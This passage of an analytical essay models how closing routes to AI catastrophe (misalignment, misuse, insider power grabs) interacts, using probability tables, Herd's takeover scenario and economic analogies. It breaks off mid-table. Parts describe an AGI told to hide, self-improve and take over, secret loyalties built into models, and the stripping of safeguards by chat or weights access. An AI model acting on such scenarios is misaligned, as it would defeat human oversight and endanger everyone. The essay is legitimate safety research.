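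No one can be sure that a small disaster will stay small, either. A virus that its makers expect to kill ten million people might kill nearly everyone. Even if a smaller attack would serve as a warning and raise the later chance of survival from 40% to 50%, letting it happen lowers the overall chance of survival if the risk of it becoming a full catastrophe is above 20%.

People can also learn from an attack that fails. Investigators who stop one can publish how close the attackers came and which safeguards failed, leaving out the details that would help someone try again. A foiled plot will probably frighten governments less than ten million deaths would, but it could still persuade some of them to act.

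## Checking whether blocking one route changes the others

Closing one route can also make the others more or less likely, which the calculations so far leave out.

Suppose misalignment has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, misuse has a 40% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of survival is 50% × 60%, or 30%. If researchers solve alignment completely, the gain depends on how the risk from misuse changes.

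| Effect of solving alignment on misuse | Misuse afterwards | Survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems strengthen defences | 20% | 80% | 50 points |
| No effect | 40% | 60% | 30 points |
| Obedient systems help people misuse them | 60% | 40% | 10 points |

With misalignment gone, each percentage point added to the risk of misuse reduces the gain by one point. At 70% the gain is zero, because misuse alone is then as likely to cause catastrophe as the two routes were together. Above 70%, solving alignment would make catastrophe more likely.

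Correlated routes, by contrast, may occur together without either affecting the other. A stand-alone probability for misuse may not be the right figure for the table, because it is estimated as if the other routes were closed, without specifying how. Researchers could close the misalignment route by learning to align superintelligence, or governments could close it by preventing anyone from building it. The danger of misuse would be very different in the two cases, so a planner has to tell her forecasters which one she means.

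### How aligned AI could make misuse less likely

If people could rely on very capable AI systems to do what they were asked, defenders would have far more help. The systems could find and fix software flaws, design vaccines, watch for early signs of an attack, and help officials understand a crisis quickly enough to respond well. Without alignment, nobody could safely hand over this work, because a system with other aims might leave a flaw unrepaired for its own later use. That is much of the case for putting alignment first, and Barak gave a similar reason when he said that governments need AI they can trust.

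Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes three promising groups of applications. The first would help people anticipate and plan for new dangers, the second would help rival groups cooperate, for example through automated negotiation, and the third would target particular risks. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers how aligned AI could serve as a protective "wrapper" around society. If defence gained a decisive advantage in the domains that matter, people would depend less on agreements that are hard to reach, such as a pause.

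Small improvements in defence could matter a great deal. Suppose an attacker needs only one of 100 weaknesses, and defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each one in time. Their chance of fixing them all is only 37%. If aligned AI raised the 99% to 99.9%, their chance of fixing them all would rise to 90%. But an attacker with an equally good system would find the weaknesses sooner, so defence improves only if defenders gain more than attackers do.

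Soares wrote that once humanity had cleared every hurdle on his list, the remaining risks, including misuse, would look "much more moderate and tractable". He was optimistic that the people in charge would by then behave reasonably. But his hurdles include much more than technical alignment, and clearing them all, including the one about leaks, would already have dealt with a good part of misuse. His remark therefore offers little support for the top row of the table, since it gives little reason to expect the same fall in misuse if researchers found a technical solution and nothing else on the list changed.

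Aligned AI also has to arrive early enough to help. Suppose the 40% risk of misuse comes from two stages with equal risk, one before anyone has an aligned system capable of strengthening defences and one after. Each stage then carries a risk of about 22.5%. Even if aligned AI removed all the risk in the second stage, the total risk of misuse would still be about 22.5%, above the 20% in the table. Seizures of power could well happen in the early stage, because a government can begin one with weaker systems.

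### How obedient AI could make misuse more likely

Nielsen's doomsday cult could get its virus from an AI perfectly aligned with the cult's values. Matuschak argues in *Aligned AI still poses terrible risk* that alignment prevents such attacks only if people with good values control every sufficiently capable system, and he thinks it would be hard to stop such systems from spreading.

Obedient AI appeals to an autocrat because it never refuses orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. Leaders can't mistreat them or their families too badly without risking a revolt, and soldiers and police can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both of these restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly warns that a dictator could build an army and police force of completely loyal drones and robots.

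*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that someone who wants to misuse an AI for a plan with many steps needs it to keep pursuing their goals, which a badly misaligned system won't reliably do. Techniques that make AI predictable and useful therefore make it a better tool for anyone who controls it.

But much of this alignment will happen anyway. Companies can't sell systems that ignore customers' instructions, so they have good reason to make AI obedient enough for ordinary work, which is often obedient enough for harmful work too. If the 40% for misuse already assumes obedient commercial systems, further research on problems such as detecting deception in superhuman AI may not raise that figure much. The 60% is more plausible if AI still lacks reliability, so that a would-be dictator who doesn't trust it with his army today would do so once researchers had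 solved the problem.

Whether alignment increases misuse also depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that cared about everyone's interests would not help one person dominate the rest, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that alignment in this broad sense need not increase misuse. They suggest that an AGI with the firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. But they doubt that many customers want an assistant that intentionally refuses them. Some safety researchers also want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it, which would also let people redirect it.

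The same techniques can instil bad goals as easily as good ones. How easily an attacker could use them depends on his access:

- Anyone who can chat with a model can try to talk it out of its safeguards.
- Retraining it with human feedback requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model.
- Changing the internal patterns that represent honesty or a desire for power requires access to the model's inner workings.
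- Someone with the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, can do all of these.

Partial success at alignment could be worse than no success. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider alignment that is good enough to help someone carry out a single catastrophic attack but not good enough to reduce the risk of takeover much. Suppose, in the example, that a project lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 45% but raises the chance of misuse from 40% to 50%. The chance of survival then falls from 30% to 27.5%. They think research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, does not lead to misuse in this direct way.

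A developer who knows how to align a system may still skip the work because a rival is close behind. Developers have as much reason to apply a solution as to find one, since failing at either could kill everyone, including them, but this would motivate only those who believe the danger is serious. If others skip the work, the risk from misalignment does not fall to zero, though the risk from misuse does not rise. If misalignment risk fell only to 10%, the gain would be 24 percentage points instead of 30.

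### Herd's scenario

Alignment researcher Seth Herd thinks researchers can probably solve alignment, at least in the sense of getting an AI to do what the person in charge means. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he explains why he fears this would not be enough.

Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because this seems easier than giving them good values and partly because the people running AI projects like power. In principle, the owners of the first AGI could use it to prevent anyone else from building one, which is called a *pivotal act*, but Herd doubts they will. Unless progress is very sudden, they would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world to stop new ones. That could fail or lead to nuclear war, and they might not dare to try.

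More and more people would then control AGIs capable of improving themselves. Eventually someone would tell theirs to hide, build its own factories, grow more intelligent and take over. Herd thinks the first to do this would probably win, so even owners who would rather live in peace have a reason to strike first.

The number of owners matters a great deal. The table below covers 20 years and assumes that each owner has an independent 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of successfully taking over. It also assumes that there is no other form of misuse.

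| Independent owners | Misuse after solving alignment | Gain from solving alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 37 points |
| 5 | 63% | 7 points |
| 6 | 70% | 0 points |
| 10 | 87% | −17 points |

A commenter on the post argued that two of its premises conflict. If whoever attacks first wins, then a pivotal act can't be so difficult, since a successful first attack would be one. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult, bloody and dangerous, so people may put it off until it is even bloodier, and the worst person may be the one who finally does it. His reply removes the contradiction but weakens the scenario. If the owners of the first AGI would find it hard to defeat rivals who have nothing comparable, later attackers should find it even harder to defeat rivals who have AGI of their own. The first to attack would still have the advantage if weapons improved much faster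 than defences in the meantime, which Herd seems to expect.

Another commenter denied that most of the world favours attackers so strongly, and thought biotechnology came closest to doing so. Others expected every owner to receive superhuman advice that treating the situation as winner-takes-all would lead to disaster. That seems right for owners who want to avoid disaster, but the advice would not restrain an owner willing to accept enormous destruction in return for power.

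Herd raised the comparison with nuclear weapons. Deterrence and agreements against proliferation have prevented nuclear war so far, but only nine countries have these weapons. A commenter replied that more participants might strengthen deterrence, because everyone else would have a reason to unite against an aggressor. If so, the 1% in the table would fall as the number of owners rose. But deterrence requires the others to know who is attacking, and the attacker in Herd's scenario prepares in secret.

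Giving AI good values instead of obedience would avoid much of this. A commenter objected that anyone with the weights of an open model can easily remove its values and leave only obedience.

After the discussion, Herd still thought that none of the suggestions solved the problem. He concluded that humanity could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, if a handful of governments controlled these systems. He hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments over. They would use their own AGI to enforce the moratorium and later to work out how to give AI good values. So Herd, too, sees aligned AI as a way to block the misuse route, but he is unsure whether the people who control it would use it that way, and a technical result can't settle that question.

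### Limiting access and spreading power

"Misuse" has so far covered both attacks by outsiders, such as a terrorist releasing a virus, and seizures of power by insiders, such as a president using a robot army. Measures against one may make the other more likely, so we can split the 40% chance of catastrophe from misuse into a 20% chance from outsiders and a 25% chance from insiders. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding both is still 60% (80% × 75%).

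Blocking the first of these routes raises the chance of survival from 30% to 37.5% if nothing else changes. But the usual measures, which include guarding the weights of the best models and keeping those models from the public, also leave a few people with powers that nobody else has. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually use it to build up power for themselves. Unlike the leaders of a traditional coup, they would not need many human conspirators.

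*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats exclusive access to advanced AI as a danger in itself, because it could give a few officials superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking. According to Forethought, which published the report, exclusive access also worsens two other dangers. A head of state could ask the AI how best to fill the army with systems loyal only to him, and the head of a company could have it build undetectable secret loyalties into other systems.

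If limits on access raised insider risk from 25% to 40%, the whole gain from stopping outside attacks would disappear. The same would happen if they raised the risk of misalignment from 50% to 60%, which they could do by shutting out independent safety researchers, who rely on widely available models. But limits on access might also leave fewer developers racing each other, which would make misalignment less likely. If that risk fell to 45%, the gain would rise from 7.5 percentage points to about 11.

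Some ways of preventing misuse avoid the problem because they don't restrict AI. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) stress that biological risk also depends on the user's expertise and on access to laboratory tools and materials. Screening orders for synthetic DNA therefore makes an attack harder without giving anyone exclusive use of a powerful model. Stockpiling protective equipment doesn't give anyone exclusive use either.

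Work against concentration of power has the opposite side effect. If it prevented insiders from seizing power and changed nothing else, it would raise the chance of survival from 30% to 40%. But if it stopped insiders by giving many more people access to dangerous capabilities, the chance of a catastrophic attack by outsiders might double from 20% to 40%, and the chance of survival would fall back to 30%.

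The size of this effect depends on the remedy. Among the remedies that Davidson and colleagues recommend, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and closer government oversight of AI projects spread no capability. Buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers might support more developers, who could then compete harder. Sharing the best systems with several institutions gives more people access, though far fewer than publishing the weights would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard publishing the weights as a trade-off, since it gives more people a chance to misuse the model but also keeps a few people from monopolising it.

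Solving alignment could also affect the two kinds of misuse differently. If aligned AI halved the risk from outsiders to 10% but doubled the risk from insiders to 50%, the chance of survival after solving alignment would be 45%, a gain of 15 percentage points. That is half the gain in the simple calculation. An estimate of how aligned AI would affect terrorism therefore can't be used as an estimate of its effect on misuse as a whole.

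### Evidence on which effect is larger

Researchers can partly test whether aligned AI helps defenders more than attackers. They could run one series of simulated attacks in which neither side has AI help, and another in which both sides have the same AI system. If attacks succeeded less often in the second series, that would be evidence for the top row of the first table. They would need separate trials for hacking and for biological attacks, because the results may differ. They would also need to copy the conditions of real organisations, which may not have installed the defences that work in a laboratory.

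The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence may also speed up attacks. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. The report leaves open whether investing in defensive AI will make people safer overall.

For cybersecurity, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many AI tools have shown promise in analysing malicious software, but it leans towards the view that AI favours attackers. It gives two reasons: AI can carry out an attack in minutes, before human defenders can respond, and many organisations struggle with even basic security. Both reasons are partly about human slowness. Alignment research might give people enough trust in defensive AI to let it act without waiting for approval, and it could then respond as quickly as the attacker. That trust would do less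 for an organisation that never installs the defence.

These reviews offer little evidence about whether aligned AI would help people seize power. The relevant evidence is who controls the most capable systems and whether anyone can stop them from misusing those systems. A planner could look at how many independent groups have such a system and how far ahead the leader is. She could also ask whether outsiders can check a system for secret loyalties, and whether an AI in military use would refuse an order to attack parliament. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite findings that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that developers have instilled. Finding a way to make good behaviour survive such retraining would be a strong reason to lower the 60%.

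People can also build defences before alignment is solved. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that some applications may hasten the arrival of dangerous AI more than others. Automated negotiation tools, for instance, seem peripheral to progress in AI itself. If such work first lowered the risk from misuse from 40% to 20%, solving alignment would gain 40 percentage points instead of 30, provided that solving alignment left the misuse risk unchanged.

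A planner who can't tell whether solving alignment would, on balance, raise or lower the risk from misuse may still be able to use the simple calculation. If she thinks that risk is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 60% after researchers solve alignment, her expected gain is the average of 50, 30 and 10 percentage points, which is 30. If she is more pessimistic and gives these outcomes chances of 20%, 30% and 50%, her expected gain falls to 24 points.

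## Valuing efforts that need each other

Closing one route increases how much closing the others would achieve, even if it doesn't change how likely they are. Suppose there are only two routes to catastrophe, which are independent and each have a stand-alone probability of 90%. The chance of survival is 1%. Closing either route alone raises it to 10%, a gain of 9 percentage points, while closing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 99 points.

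The two separate gains add up to only 18 points. The other 81 come from the futures in which both routes would strike (90% × 90%). Closing one route saves none of those futures, and closing both saves all of them. If there are no other routes, the same is true of any pair, independent or not:

gain from closing both = P(only A strikes) + P(only B strikes) + P(both strike)

Even if a critic shows that each effort achieves little by itself, the pair may therefore achieve much. Each effort looks weak because it wouldn't prevent catastrophe in futures where either route would suffice, but the pair would. This is why closing the last route gained so much more than closing the first in the earlier example of five routes at 50%.

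Two efforts can be worth more together than separately even if each only partly succeeds. Halving one of the 90% routes gains 4.5 points, and halving both gains about 29. But this extra value almost vanishes when the risks are small. With two routes at 2%, closing either one alone gains 1.96 points and closing both gains 3.96, only 0.04 points more than the sum of the separate gains.

### When the whole set is affordable

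Suppose closing either of the 90% routes costs $10 billion, and a funder could instead spend her money on something that adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of survival per $1 billion.

| Budget | Gain from closing routes | Gain from the other use |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 9 points | 15 points |
| $20 billion | 99 points | 30 points |

With $10 billion, she should follow the argument's advice and move her money away from targeted work, but doing so with $20 billion would lose her 69 points. She could easily make this mistake by judging applications one at a time. Each proposal to close a route is worth 9 points on its own, compared with 15 for the other use of the money, so she would reject both proposals even though she could afford to fund them together.

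This works only if the set is nearly complete. If a third route also had a 90% chance and nobody could close it, closing the first two would gain 9.9 points instead of 99. The later closures also have to be reasonably likely. If the first closure is certain to succeed, spending the $20 billion on the routes beats the alternative only if the second has more than about a 23% chance of success. An alignment researcher who says that her work will pay off once other people have dealt with bioweapons and dictators is also making a claim about whether those people will succeed.

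### Weakest links, products and layers

All this assumes that survival is a product, but efforts can combine in other ways. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) imagined an island where each citizen builds the stretch of sea wall on his own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so raising any other stretch is useless. Hirshleifer called this a *weakest link*.

Michael Kremer's *O-ring theory* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes production in which every task has to succeed, so one bad worker can ruin the others' work. The value of the output is proportional to the product of the workers' reliabilities, just as the chance of survival is the product of the chances of escaping each independent route.

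With *layers*, one success is enough. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020) described three layers of defence, any of which can stop a danger from causing extinction: people can prevent it from starting, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough for some of them to survive a global disaster.

The table combines two efforts, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with an 80% chance, in each of these ways. The chances are independent in the last two columns.

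| | Weakest link | Product | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of success now | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Gain from raising the 50% to 60% | 10 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Gain from raising the 80% to 90% | 0 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Gain from doing both | 10 points | 14 points | 6 points |

In a product, doing both gains slightly more than the sum of the separate gains (14 points against 13), so the efforts are complements. With layers, doing both gains less than the sum of the separate gains (6 points against 7), so they are substitutes. An extra ten points helps more when added to the weaker effort in a product, but to the stronger effort with layers.

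Survival is a strict weakest link only in special cases. One is when people know the dates, as in the earlier example with a pandemic due ten years before a takeover. Another is when the less likely route would strike only in futures where the more likely one would strike too. Outside such cases, smaller dangers matter too. With independent routes at 60% and 30%, closing the smaller one still raises the chance of survival by 12 percentage points.

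Kremer used the product to explain why skilled people tend to work together. Suppose two workers are 90% reliable, two are 50% reliable, and each job needs two workers. If the reliable workers share one job and the unreliable workers share the other, they complete 1.06 jobs on average (81% + 25%), while mixed pairs complete 0.9. The competent and incompetent worlds in an earlier section had a better average chance of survival for the same reason.

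For layers, suppose an engineered virus has a 50% chance of getting past prevention, a 40% chance of then getting past the response, and a 10% chance of then getting past human resilience. The risk of extinction is 2%. Halving any one of these chances lowers the risk to 1%, and halving a second lowers it only to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues nevertheless recommended putting significant effort into all three layers. This is consistent with the layers being substitutes, because each one usually becomes harder to improve as people work on it.

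### Four ways to survive AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, set out the four-layer model of AI doom that came up earlier. In their model, humanity survives if any one of four stories comes true:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
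- **Alignment:** very powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each story has its own difficulty. A ban, for example, needs the whole world to agree, even though every country would like the benefits of advanced AI. Oversight has to become more reliable as systems become more powerful.

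Cappelen and colleagues give the chances that two imaginary people, an "alignment fan" and a "cultural plateau fan", assign to each story. Each chance is conditional on the stories above it having failed. The last two rows of the table follow from these figures if the other chances stay the same.

| | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 30% |
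| Alignment | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that AI destroys humanity | 21.6% | 47.9% |
| Reduction if a ban becomes 10 points likelier | 2.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Reduction if alignment becomes 10 points likelier | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |

If ten points are equally hard to add to either layer, each of them gains more from strengthening the layer they already trust more. If these were separate routes, each would do better to work on the route they thought people were less likely to escape.

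Modest disagreements about layers can produce very different totals. Someone who gives every story a 90% chance puts the risk of destruction at one in 10,000, while someone who gives each a 10% chance puts it at 66%. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three. The conclusion that the risk is probably at least 5% does not depend on this error. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must also believe there is a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work to get the risk down to 5%.

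They also point out that much depends on whether the layers fail independently. Shared causes make survival more likely when they link routes, but less likely when they link layers. If two layers each fail half the time, both fail in 25% of futures when they are independent and in 50% when they always fail together. A rushed company that neglects both alignment and oversight is therefore more dangerous than one would estimate by treating the two failures as independent.

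A planner who borrows this model has to check which routes each layer blocks. Cappelen and colleagues read technical plateau strongly, so that it stops terrorists from destroying humanity with AI as well as stopping AI from doing so itself. Alignment is less clear. On their wording, an AI that obeys a doomsday cult has goals that fail to protect humanity, so the alignment layer has failed. But many people use "alignment" to mean that an AI does what its operator wants. If someone uses it that way and gives every layer a 50% chance, the resulting 6.25% leaves out misuse. Suppose misuse has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe if neither plateau happens. The total risk is then

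25% × (1 − 75% × 60%) = 13.75%

which is more than twice as high. The plateaus in this calculation are layers against both routes, while alignment and oversight are layers against only one of them.

### Telling layers from routes

A planner can find out which structure she faces by imagining that one effort fails completely and all the others succeed. If catastrophe follows, that effort blocks a route of its own. If another effort prevents the catastrophe, the two are layers. Screening of DNA orders and outbreak response are layers, because health officials can still contain the virus if screening fails. Alignment blocks a route of its own, because containing viruses does not stop a misaligned AI from taking over by other means.

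Confusing the two can lead to very bad decisions. Suppose a planner is considering four independent safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing. The table shows the chance of survival as she makes them perfect one at a time.

| Safeguards made perfect | If they guard separate routes | If they are layers against one route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% |
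| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The first perfect safeguard gains 6.25 points in either case, so she can't tell from its value whether the safeguards are layers or guard separate routes. If they are layers and she thinks they guard separate routes, she will pay for three more that gain nothing. She will also believe that humanity is almost certainly doomed when it is probably safe. The opposite mistake is worse. If they guard separate routes and she thinks they are layers, she will stop after the first, confident that the danger is over, when the chance of survival is only 12.5%.

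Lists of things that must go right often mix efforts that need each other with layers, which can stand in for one another. Some items on Soares's list are partly layers, so multiplying the chances of getting each of them right underestimates the chance of survival.

Most real programmes contain both structures. Suppose an engineered virus has a 50% chance of getting past screening and a 40% chance of getting past the outbreak response, while alignment has a 50% chance of failing and oversight a 60% chance. If all four failures are independent, the pandemic route has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe and the takeover route has a 30% chance, so the chance of survival is 56%.

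| What people do | Gain | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the failures of screening | 7 points | – |
| Halve the failures of outbreak response | 7 points | – |
| Halve the failures of alignment | 12 points | – |
| Halve those of screening and outbreak response | 10.5 points | 14 points |
| Halve those of screening and alignment | 20.5 points | 19 points |

Screening and outbreak response are partial substitutes, so improving one makes the other less valuable. Screening and alignment become more valuable as the other improves, because they protect against different dangers. A biosecurity specialist who wants her work to be more valuable should therefore hope for progress in alignment more than for progress by her colleagues in biosecurity.

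### Tetanus vaccination and birth weight

These examples hold the probabilities of the other routes fixed, but those probabilities may change as people respond to one danger receding. The economists Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argued in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that, through such responses, a programme against one disease can also lower deaths from others.

*Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997) models lifespan as set by whichever cause of death comes first. Suppose one disease would kill a woman at 40 and another at 45. She has no reason to spend anything on avoiding the second, because the first would kill her anyway. If a free programme removes the first disease, avoiding the second would lengthen her life, so she has a reason to pay for it. Dow, Philipson and colleagues argue that because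 nobody can die twice, people will spread their efforts until the different causes of death are equally threatening. An evaluation of the programme that counts only deaths from the targeted disease will therefore miss part of the benefit.

They tested this with data on a United Nations programme that vaccinates pregnant women against tetanus. The vaccine protects newborns but has no direct effect on their weight. However, a mother who knows that tetanus is unlikely to kill her baby has more reason to seek good care during pregnancy, which raises birth weight. Mwabu (2008), in *The Production of Child Health in Kenya*, reports that Dow and colleagues found a strong effect of vaccination on birth weight in surveys from Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. He found a strong association in Kenya too.

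The reason for the link between vaccination and birth weight is uncertain. A referee told Mwabu that the model seemed inconsistent because it included an effect on weight that the vaccine cannot have. He agreed that the figure must reflect other things vaccinated mothers do, which his data did not record. Those mothers may be responding to their babies' better prospects. But health workers may also give a woman other care when they vaccinate her, which could make her baby heavier without any such response.

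More direct evidence comes from household spending in Senegal, which introduced large subsidies for anti-malaria products in 2009. Rossi and Villar studied the subsidies in *Private Health Investments Under Competing Risks*. If malaria had been discouraging parents from investing in their children's health, the subsidies should have led families to spend more of their own money on malaria and on other diseases. Health spending in the regions with malaria did catch up with spending elsewhere.

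Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks*, accepts the weakest-link argument for people who know when each disease would kill them, but rejects it for everyone else. If the dates are uncertain, the hazards add up. Suppose the hazards are constant, and life expectancy would be 20 years with one disease alone and 30 with another alone. With both, it would be 12 years. Halving the hazard of the second disease would raise this to 15, but under a strict weakest-link model it would add nothing. People therefore have reason to fight the less urgent disease even before the other is under control.

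Chang still thinks it plausible that different kinds of prevention are complements, but he shows that people may not treat them that way. Spending on living longer leaves a family less to spend on living well, and if that matters enough to them, they may respond to help with one disease by spending less on another. He also predicts that where many diseases are common and none dominates, a programme against one of them will achieve little at first. This is the many-routes argument applied to medicine, but it is limited to the programme's early effects.

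If governments behaved like the families in Senegal, closing one route to AI catastrophe could gain more than its pivotal probability. In the example with two 90% routes, closing one gains 9 points. If closing it persuaded a government to cut the other route's probability from 90% to 60%, the gain would be 39 points. But officials might instead relax, and if the other route rose to 95%, the gain would be only 4 points. The health studies are weak evidence about which response to expect, because a parent who neglects prevention may lose her own child, while a government can leave the expense to others.

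### Paying to avert several catastrophes

The efforts can also be linked by their cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, ask which disasters a society should pay to avert when averting each one would take a noticeable share of everyone's income. They consider catastrophes such as nuclear terrorism or a severe epidemic, which make people permanently poorer and can happen repeatedly.

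Suppose two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date. People would give up 40% of their consumption, now and at that date, to avert one of them, and 60% to avert both. If averting each one costs 35%, society does best by averting exactly one, even though each project would be worth buying on its own. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so giving up another 35% hurts them more.

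In the general version, w is the largest share of consumption that people would give up for ever to avert a catastrophe, and τ is the share it would actually cost. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and is greater than 1. Then

benefit B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

cost K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score, where

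score = (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". In one of their examples, η is 2. Averting the first catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs one third of consumption. Averting the second or the third is worth 37.5% and costs 20%.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| The first | 1.33 |
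| The first and second | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The second and third | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the first. But adding the next best project would then lead it to avert the first and second, which is not the best set, because averting the first costs so much that it crowds out something better. Many small projects together can have the same effect. If averting each of a large number of identical catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should stop after averting 17.

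This is almost the reverse of the survival product. People would give up 40% of consumption to avert a certain catastrophe if a second one is going to happen anyway, but only 33% if there is no second one. The second catastrophe will make them poor, and poor people place more value on what they can save. With routes to extinction, a second open route makes closing the first less valuable, because there may be no one left to benefit.

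The difference also affects the value of partial success. For Martin and Pindyck, halving the rate at which a catastrophe occurs is worth more than half as much as eliminating it. In the earlier example with yearly hazards, halving the takeover hazard gained 6.8 points, less than half of the 18 points gained by eliminating it.

A planner facing extinction risks may need to consider both effects. Suppose closing a route costs 30% of everyone's consumption forever, and the value of surviving is proportional to the consumption that remains. If each of two routes has a 90% chance of causing extinction, closing neither gives 1% of the value of a safe and rich future, closing one gives 7%, and closing both gives 49%. If each has a 20% chance, the figures are 64%, 56% and 49%, so it is best to close neither. Alignment research and screening of DNA orders cost far less than 30% of world consumption,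 so the survival product matters much more for them than the crowding out. An effort that required giving up much of the wealth AI might create would be closer to the case that Martin and Pindyck describe.

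## Choosing between individual and collective measures of impact

Suppose two routes are certain to lead to catastrophe unless someone closes them, and two teams can each close one.

| What the teams do | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Neither closes its route | 0% |
| Only team A closes its route | 0% |
| Only team B closes its route | 0% |
| Both close their routes | 100% |

A team's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with its work and what would have happened without it. If neither team is working, starting alone would achieve nothing. If both succeed, each can truthfully say that everyone would have died without it, and so claim to have raised survival by 100 percentage points. Their claims add up to 200 points, although survival has risen by only 100.

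The argument that blocking one route changes little relies on counterfactual impact. Someone might object that this is the wrong measure when efforts depend on each other and no single effort makes the difference. Philosophers have argued about the same problem since the 1980s.

### Parfit's two shooters

"Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes errors people make in working out what their acts achieve. In one case, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other. Anyone who counts only the effects of single acts has to conclude that neither X nor Y did anything wrong, which Parfit thought absurd.

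His solution was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Likewise, a person may be obliged to do something because it belongs to a set of acts that together help people. On this principle, neither idle team can use the other as an excuse.

Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, the group could include the dancer Fred Astaire, because the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. The limit also excuses people who respond sensibly to a harm they can't prevent. Suppose X has given a man a fatal and painful poison. Y knows this and kills him painlessly a few minutes early to save someone else. Only X has harmed him. Similarly, if team B refuses to work and team A therefore does something else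 useful, only team B is to blame for the catastrophe.

Eggleston (2003) argued in *Does Participation Matter?* that Parfit's chapter is inconsistent. Parfit also describes four people who are about to save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth who could either join them or save ten other people on her own. In his view, she should save the ten, because the miners will live without her help. Here Parfit counts only the difference she makes. But if taking part in a group that does good is itself a reason to act, she has a reason to join the four, and ten people would die if she acted on it.

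Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replied that one can condemn both shooters without giving any weight to membership of a group. Each shot starts a process that would kill the man if nothing else did, and this tendency to cause harm can make it wrong. That seems a good answer for the shooters but doesn't help a planner much. Closing one of two routes also tends to save people, but before paying to close one, she still has to know whether anyone will close the other. *Overdetermination and Obligation* holds that the agents' intentions make the difference, which also helps more with assigning blame than with dividing a budget.

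Parfit had abandoned his principle long before this exchange. In his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He had come to think that the two shooters together act wrongly, but that neither acts wrongly individually if we judge each act only by its actual effects. Each may still deserve blame, since he may have had every reason to expect his shot to kill.

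The draft also separates two questions that a planner could easily confuse. One is what team A should do, taking team B's behaviour as given, and the other is what the teams should do together, which includes deciding what team B does.

Parfit calls a situation a "flat valley" when nobody can improve things alone but trying does no harm. Anyone in a flat valley should try if there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. Parfit noted that this changes if trying has even a small downside, because a lone effort then makes things slightly worse. This applies to the two teams, although they may seem to be in a flat valley, so team A needs some idea of how likely team B is to succeed.

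### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint benefit into shares that add up to the total. Imagine that the participants join one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. If v is the most that a given set of participants can achieve, then

Shapley value of A = average over all orders of [v(A and everyone before A) − v(everyone before A)]

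Two teams can join in only two orders.

| Order of joining | Credit to team A | Credit to team B |
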